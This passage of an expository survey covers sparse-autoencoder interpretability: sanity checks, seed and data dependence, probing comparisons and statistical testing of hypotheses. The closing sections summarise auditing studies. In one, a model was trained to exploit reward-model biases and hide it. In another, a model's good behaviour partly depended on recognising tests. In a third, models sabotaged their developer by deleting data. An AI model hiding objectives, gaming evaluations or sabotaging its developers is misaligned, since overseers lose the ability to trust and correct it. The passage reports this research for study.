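Reconstruction error is an average over inputs, so a concept that occurs once in 100,000 inputs contributes very little to it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect on artificial data built from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. The most common features occurred in about one activation in 16, and the rarest in about one in 316,000. The team gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, to match the data.

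All four SAE architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features. JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which applies TopK's limit to a batch of inputs instead of each one) and Matryoshka (which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones) recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common features. A researcher could not have told from the reconstruction scores alone that TopK had found several times as many features as the others.

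The uneven frequencies explain much of this. In the distribution Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE that learns the common features can therefore reconstruct much of its input, and it can partly reconstruct the rest by combining other directions.

Even when every feature was equally common, three of the four methods recovered almost none of them, while TopK recovered 99.9%. BatchTopK, one of the three, found only 3 of the 3,200 features, yet all three explained about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active features for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions. The features in this test were random and independent, unlike real concepts. TopK also did best on a separate benchmark with correlated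 features, but it had no such clear advantage on activations from real language models.

Since an SAE learns common concepts first, its training text affects which concepts it finds. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the activations of a small Qwen chat model, one using web text and the other using chatbot conversations. They then tried to reconstruct the model's refusal direction, which they had calculated by subtracting the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. They needed more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to reconstruct it better than a single latent from the conversation SAE did.

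The most important latent in the conversation SAE was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The closest match in the other SAE was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they appeared. Kissane and colleagues suggest that web text often mentions harmful things but rarely contains harmful instructions, so a latent for such instructions would have been useful too rarely to be included in the dictionary.

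The training text mattered more than the model that produced the activations. An SAE trained on conversations, with activations from the version of Qwen without chat training, reconstructed the refusal direction better than the web-text SAE trained on the chat model. Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE for each combination, so chance may account for part of the difference. They could notice the missing latent because they already knew the refusal direction from a comparison of labelled instructions. A user of the web-text SAE who didn't know about that direction would have had no reason to suspect that a latent was missing.

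### Testing the scores against randomness

Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a real language model, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. To test whether these scores show that an SAE has learned anything, Korznikov and colleagues trained three kinds of SAE with some parts kept at or near random values. The first kind had fixed random decoder directions, and the second had fixed random encoder weights. In the third, which they call soft-frozen, the decoder's directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

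The table gives their scores for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, using BatchTopK. Single-latent probing is the accuracy of a probe that reads only the most useful latent for each label. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others, such as its language.

| SAE | Variance explained | Single-latent probing | Causal editing |
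|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.87 on interpretability and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90, measured by how well descriptions of the latents predict their activity. The frozen encoder did far worse, with about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

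Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that their baselines match trained SAEs. Their headline comparison uses the best baseline for each score, and no single baseline did well on all of them. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing, and 20 of 30 comparisons of causal editing.

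The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Its directions can take the form 0.8r + 0.6u, where r is the random starting point and u is any direction at right angles to it. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random r is almost perpendicular to any given concept, so a latent can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with that concept, compared with typically about 0.02 for two random directions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has almost no chance of pointing exactly at a given concept, but a latent can be useful without an exact match.

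The frozen decoder is the more convincing test of the probing score. Its directions were entirely random, yet its best latents were nearly as informative as the trained SAE's. Its encoder could still learn, but the number of latents probably helped too, because a few out of 73,728 are likely to correlate with almost any label. A good single-latent probing score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own concepts.

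Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE, much as researchers do to test probes. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. They also added a control that gave a token a new random embedding every time it occurred, so the activations carried no consistent information about the token.

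Language models described the latents from trained and random networks about equally well, especially in the larger networks. Heap and colleagues then measured how widely each latent's activity spread across tokens. A latent active only on "file" has a low spread, while one active on many words about deadlines has a high spread.

| Network | Interpretability score | Spread over tokens |
|---|---|---|
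| Trained | High | Increases with depth |
| Random weights | Often similar to trained | Mostly low, with no increase like the trained network's |
| Control with new embeddings | Near chance | High at every depth |

Only the trained network combined a high interpretability score with a spread that increased in later layers. Neither measure alone would have distinguished it, since the random networks also scored well on interpretability and the control's spread also increased in later layers.

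In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several commenters blamed the evaluation method more than the SAEs. One pointed out that latents active on a single token are the easiest to describe, and that random networks produce many of them. Another comment quoted a 2023 test by Anthropic on a one-layer model with random weights. The SAE trained on that model had many single-token latents, but the researchers could not make much sense of the others.

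The two sides disagree less than the paper's title suggests. Heap and colleagues also say that trained networks have more complex features than random ones, and they cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted far more structure from the trained networks. But their result shows that a high average interpretability score doesn't prove an SAE has found something the network learned. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training frozen baselines alongside every new design, with several random seeds, and reporting the gap on each score separately.

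### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Training an SAE starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner whether matched by encoder or decoder direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

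By this standard, the SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 latents in Pythia 160M and 30% of about 131,000 in Llama 3 8B. The share of latents found in only one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of these unshared latents were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other SAE was active on fragments of longer words. A researcher who trained only that other SAE might never have found the legal latent.

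One possible explanation is that several dictionaries describe the same structure equally well. Suppose a network encodes a variable as a circle. One SAE might cover it with latents at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with latents at 60°, 180° and 300°. Both could reconstruct every point on the circle, but no latent in one has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any latent in the other, so the test would count none of them as shared. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved concepts may cause much of the instability this way.

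*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites further support from Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in small subspaces that recur across seeds. This makes the instability less worrying for researchers who study groups of latents, but those who treat each latent as a separate concept would still get a different list of concepts from each SAE.

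More training data makes latents more reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, the share of closely matching latents rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although reconstruction with 5 million was already close to that of the 500-million-token SAE. Reproducibility also depends on architecture. Paulo and Belrose found standard SAEs more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs, but TopK SAEs recovered the most features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. An architecture that recovers known features better in one setting may therefore be less reproducible in another.

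### Choosing what to name

After training, researchers still have to choose which latents to report, and the obvious choice is those with clear descriptions. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs, only a quarter of latents had descriptions that scored above 0.8, so using that cut-off would exclude the other three quarters. Some of those are probably meaningless, but others may represent something that neither people nor language models have a convenient phrase for. A low score does not distinguish the two, so selecting latents by score brings back the streetlight problem.

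The preference can also influence training, since developers use interpretability scores to compare SAEs. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on smaller sets of activations, chosen either at random or to be as different from each other as possible. The second method gave higher interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons, but random selection generally gave better reconstruction. A developer relying on interpretability scores would often have chosen the SAE that represented the network less accurately.

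A clear description of a unit can also be wrong. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi, Adam Pearce and colleagues examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual units in BERT. A unit's top sentences often shared an obvious theme within one dataset but a different theme in another. Directions that combined several units produced the same illusion. Each dataset covers only a small part of the language, and its sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. Someone who looked at only one dataset would have found a convincing name for the unit and no sign that it was incomplete.

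Drawing examples from several datasets is a simple precaution, but it may not reveal absorption, because examples where a latent is active do not show where it should have been active but was not. It also does not help when a concept is spread over a group of latents. Bhalla and colleagues warn that someone who inspects the latents one at a time may find no meaning or imagine a false one.

Unlike concepts missing from a probe's labels, unnamed latents remain in the dictionary, with a record of the inputs that activate them. Another researcher can return to them later with better examples or a better idea of what to look for.

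## Using discovery to propose concepts and supervised tests to check them

An unnamed latent becomes more useful once someone can say what it detects and check the claim on new data. Peng and colleagues argue that researchers should use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find concepts they did not know to look for, and other methods, such as probes and prompts, once they know which concept they want to detect or change. They were responding to several studies from 2025 in which SAEs did worse than much simpler methods.

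### SAEs on known concepts

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAEs with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they trained a linear probe on only the 16 or 128 SAE latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and five ordinary kinds of probe on the model's raw activations. They then picked each task's best method on validation data and scored it on separate test data, as someone building a real detector would.

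With plenty of training data, an SAE probe was the best choice on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score. The team had expected SAEs to help when labels were few, unbalanced or partly wrong, because a probe that uses a few meaningful latents should overfit less. They found no average gain in those conditions either.

Earlier work by Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced this by letting the SAE probes use every token in a text instead of only the last one. SAE probes then outperformed ordinary probes on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. When ordinary probes also had a good way to use every token, that figure fell to 8.7%.

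*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts on two Gemma models. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE latents, so each had a matching latent. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept, and the supervised methods were given 144 examples per concept. For steering, another language model rated the output on fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept, and the three ratings were combined into a score from 0 to 2.

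| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two classes' average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen using the labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The SAE latents in the last row did poorly at detecting the concepts in their own descriptions. The descriptions are probably a large part of the problem, since using the labels to choose a latent raised the score to 0.917. The other detection scores are also less impressive given that word counts alone score 0.914. Even the best method closes only about a third of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score of 1.

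Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task closer to safety work, training probes to recognise harmful requests and testing them on new kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single SAE latent could fit the training data. About 20 latents together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool.

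### What these tests imply about discovery

All of these tasks start with a concept someone has already named. Peng and colleagues reply that we should expect SAEs to do worse on them, because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. A latent that misses half the cases is a poor detector, but it can still suggest the right concept. The researcher can then label data for that concept directly and stop using the latent.

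This is a good answer to the claim that SAEs are useless, but the negative results are still evidence about discovery. A linear probe could easily find harmful intent, and a small set of SAE latents could not capture it as well. Someone who had never thought of harmful intent might therefore not have found it with this SAE. Smith and colleagues allow that the model may not represent harmful intent as one concept, in which case the probe was combining many. If the model does represent it as one concept, the SAE missed an important concept and may be missing others that nobody has a probe for.

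Researchers can also discover concepts without SAEs. HARP, the agent that searches a database of stored activations, covered the content of passages better than an SAE did. Balasubramanian and Feizi report that it also scored about ten times as high as the SAE at steering on a small set of AxBench concepts. It builds a direction for each concept it proposes, so a researcher can test the proposal immediately.

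Even an ordinary probe can lead to a discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a full stop and people's with a space. The team later ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it was also most active on punctuation. Whether a concept is already known is therefore more useful for choosing a task than for choosing a tool.

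Labels can also make SAEs more useful for known concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched latents with the tags users put on posts in online question-and-answer forums. On several forums, steering with the best matches came close to the score AxBench reports for a lightweight form of fine-tuning, though prompting was still better. They kept at most 50 matches per forum, so their result shows that a dictionary contains some latents that steer well, but not that it has one for every concept a user might want.

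### From a latent to a tested hypothesis

Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot sometimes refuses harmless requests and its developers don't know why. A researcher could combine discovery with supervised testing as follows:

1. Divide the conversations into a discovery set and a test set, keeping each user's conversations together so that near-copies do not end up in both. In the discovery set, look for latents that are stronger before refusals.
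2. State a hypothesis in words. If the most promising latent responds to song lyrics and film scripts, the hypothesis might be "the user is asking for copyrighted text".
3. Write new labelled examples, including near misses such as a request to summarise a film, quote a poem from 1800 or explain copyright law.
4. Check whether the latent separates the new examples better than word counts and an untrained network do, and whether the concept predicts refusals in the test set.
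5. Weaken the latent and see whether unnecessary refusals become rarer, compared with weakening random latents.
6. Read the refusals that the hypothesis does not explain, and the requests for copyrighted text that the model answered.

The second step can easily go wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A researcher who trusted the description would have tested the wrong hypothesis.

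The third step is much more informative when it includes near misses, which are texts that resemble examples of the suspected concept but lack it. AxBench includes texts that use a related word in a different sense. Smith and colleagues asked the model only to count the words in harmful requests, which makes the task harmless but keeps the alarming text. HARP can write its own near misses that resemble the passages it has retrieved.

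Changing something that should not matter, such as the language of the prompts, is also a useful test. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a latent that seemed to detect mentions of living rooms, with an AUC of 0.99 in English. When they translated the test prompts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The description had to be narrowed to the English phrase, which the original examples could not have revealed.

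The last step sometimes exposes a fault in the labels instead of the hypothesis. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a latent for ungrammatical text conflicted with some of the labels in CoLA, a standard set of sentences marked acceptable or unacceptable. Many of the disputed sentences looked ungrammatical. The team had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the latent matched the majority vote much more often than a probe trained on the original labels did. The language models may have made mistakes too, since native speakers had disagreed with only 13% of the labels in an earlier check.

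### Why the test needs new data

Suppose the SAE has 16,384 latents and none of them is related to refusals. If the researcher tests each one at the 5% level, she should still expect

16,384 × 0.05 ≈ 819

false hits. This average is the same whether or not the latents overlap, though overlap makes the actual number vary more.

A Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 16,384, or about 0.000003. This keeps the chance of any false hit to at most 5%, but a result must now be about 4.67 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so an effect that just passes a single test with 1,000 conversations would need about 1,000 × (4.67 / 1.96)², or 5,700, to pass the corrected test.

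The researcher can instead screen the latents on one half of the data and test the survivors on the other half. The table again covers the case where no latent is related to refusals.

| Procedure | Tests that count | p-value needed | Expected false hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every latent once | 16,384 | 0.05 | 819 |
| Test every latent with a Bonferroni correction | 16,384 | 0.000003 | 0.05 |
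| Retest the 819 hits on new data | 819 | 0.05 | 41 |
| Retest only the 20 best on new data, with a correction for 20 tests | 20 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |

New data alone would still leave 41 false hits, or about 20 if she also requires the effect to have the same direction in both halves. She therefore needs a short list or a second correction. The last procedure requires 3.02 standard errors on half the data, which is equivalent to 4.27 on all of it, so real effects are only slightly easier to detect this way than with the full Bonferroni correction.

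The greater benefit of splitting the data is an unbiased estimate of the effect's size. With 400 conversations, the correlation between an unrelated latent and refusals has a standard deviation of about 0.05. The largest of 16,384 such correlations will typically be about 0.2 in absolute value, with an uncorrected p-value of about 0.00004. If the researcher retests that latent on the same 400 conversations, she will get 0.2 again, because the data still contain the coincidence that made her choose it. On 400 new conversations, the expected correlation is zero.

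Reporting only the latents that pass also exaggerates real effects. Suppose a latent's true correlation with refusals is 0.10. With 400 conversations, its measured correlation must be at least 4.67 × 0.05, or about 0.23, to pass the Bonferroni threshold. If it passes, the reported correlation will therefore be more than double the true one.

A researcher can also fit the wording of a hypothesis to the data. If she reads the test conversations before deciding what counts as "copyrighted text", she can choose a definition that suits her results. She needs to settle the definition first, and if the hypothesis fails and she revises it, she needs to test the new version on unused data. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses an SAE trained on outside text, then applies formal statistical tests to the many concepts it finds in the data under study. Because those data did not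 influence the list of candidate concepts, correcting for the number of tests is enough to control false positives.

### HypotheSAEs

In 2025, Rajiv Movva, Kenny Peng and colleagues published HypotheSAEs, a method for finding what in a text predicts an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. It trains an SAE on embeddings, in which a model represents each whole text as one list of numbers. A regression that gives most latents a weight of zero then selects a few that predict the outcome. Finally, a language model compares texts that strongly activate each selected latent with texts that do not activate it, and writes a hypothesis such as "headlines that express surprise get more clicks".

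The method needs outcome labels, but researchers don't have to list the concepts that might predict the outcome. To check a hypothesis, they can have a language model mark which texts contain the concept, then test whether those marks predict the outcome. This tests the hypothesis as written, so a latent with a misleading description should fail.

Peng and colleagues report that HypotheSAEs produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, direct prompting and other alternatives, with roughly twice as many on real datasets. People also rated its hypotheses as more helpful. These results are probably the best evidence for their division of labour, though the two papers share most of their authors. The same group applied SAEs to human ratings of chatbot answers. They found that raters often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject those that emphasised environmental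 sustainability, which few people would have thought to test.

A statistically significant hypothesis may still reflect something that accompanies the concept rather than the concept itself. For example, celebrity names might predict clicks only because entertainment stories are popular. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) reduces this problem by accounting for variables the researcher names, such as topic, when selecting latents. HypotheSAEs finds patterns in texts and outcomes, so testing whether a network itself uses a concept would require a separate intervention.

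### Auditing models for hidden problems

Anthropic has tested discovery methods on a model with a hidden objective that the investigators did not know. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on made-up documents about reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The documents described 52 fictional biases, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

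Four teams tried to find out what was wrong with the model. Three had access to its internal activations and training data, and all identified the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and it failed. The successful teams' methods included looking for SAE latents that were highly active on documents that gave evidence of the objective, searching the training data, and prompting the model until its responses contained information it had learned to withhold.

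The fastest team used an SAE, but Marks and colleagues later found that a simpler search of the training data using text embeddings could have produced the same solution. They also found other uses of SAEs that worked better than this search. The fourth team lacked both the training data and the activations, so its failure does not show which of them mattered. The documents stated the biases outright, which made the game easier for anyone who could read them. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a similar model on which other researchers can compare methods.

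The researchers' check on their own training is a good example of a supervised test. The model might have learned only 47 separate habits, or it might have learned to do whatever it believed reward models rated highly. In the second case, it should also exploit biases it had never practised exploiting. It did so more often after training, both for the five biases left out and for new ones described in a prompt. In one case, an article in the prompt claimed that reward models rated code blocks highly, and the model put an unnecessary one in its answer to a question about solar panels. An auditor who suspected the hidden objective could make the same prediction and test it without seeing the training data.

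Anthropic followed a similar sequence with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model intended for release. According to the model's 2025 system card, researchers compared SAE latents in early and late versions of the model on tests of misbehaviour. Latents for fake or suspicious content were among those that had become more active, which suggested that the model had learned to recognise artificial tests. When the researchers suppressed representations of this kind, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

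This supports the concern that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising a test, but doesn't prove it. A latent for suspicious content might also help the model to be cautious with dishonest users, so suppressing it could increase misbehaviour even if the model hadn't recognised a test. Near misses, such as suspicious messages from real users and tests that look ordinary, would also help distinguish these explanations.

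### Concepts that neither stage can reach

Supervised tests cannot supply a concept that discovery missed. New data from the same source do not help, because the test set will usually lack whatever the discovery set lacked. In another auditing exercise, Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data. The models generally did this only when used inside Anthropic. An auditor who collected activations only from public conversations could follow every step of the workflow correctly and find no sign of sabotage.

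Using several discovery methods reduces this risk and gives a rough idea of its size. Suppose one method finds 40 concepts, another finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. If the methods are independent and all concepts are equally easy to find, there should be about 40 × 30 / 12 = 100 concepts in total, including 42 that neither method found. Ecologists use this calculation to estimate animal populations. However, two methods that run on the same inputs and favour the same kinds of concept will overlap more than independent ones would, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out any concept that neither method could find.

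Discovery may also find concepts that are hard to label. If the examples that activate a latent most strongly have nothing in common that people can recognise, nobody can write near misses for it. Researchers can still change the latent and measure the effect on the output, so they may learn that it matters without learning what it represents.

Researchers may also lack labels for a concept that is easy to name, such as a model's recognition that it is being tested. They then have to label something observable instead, such as where a prompt came from, as in the experiments on evaluation awareness.
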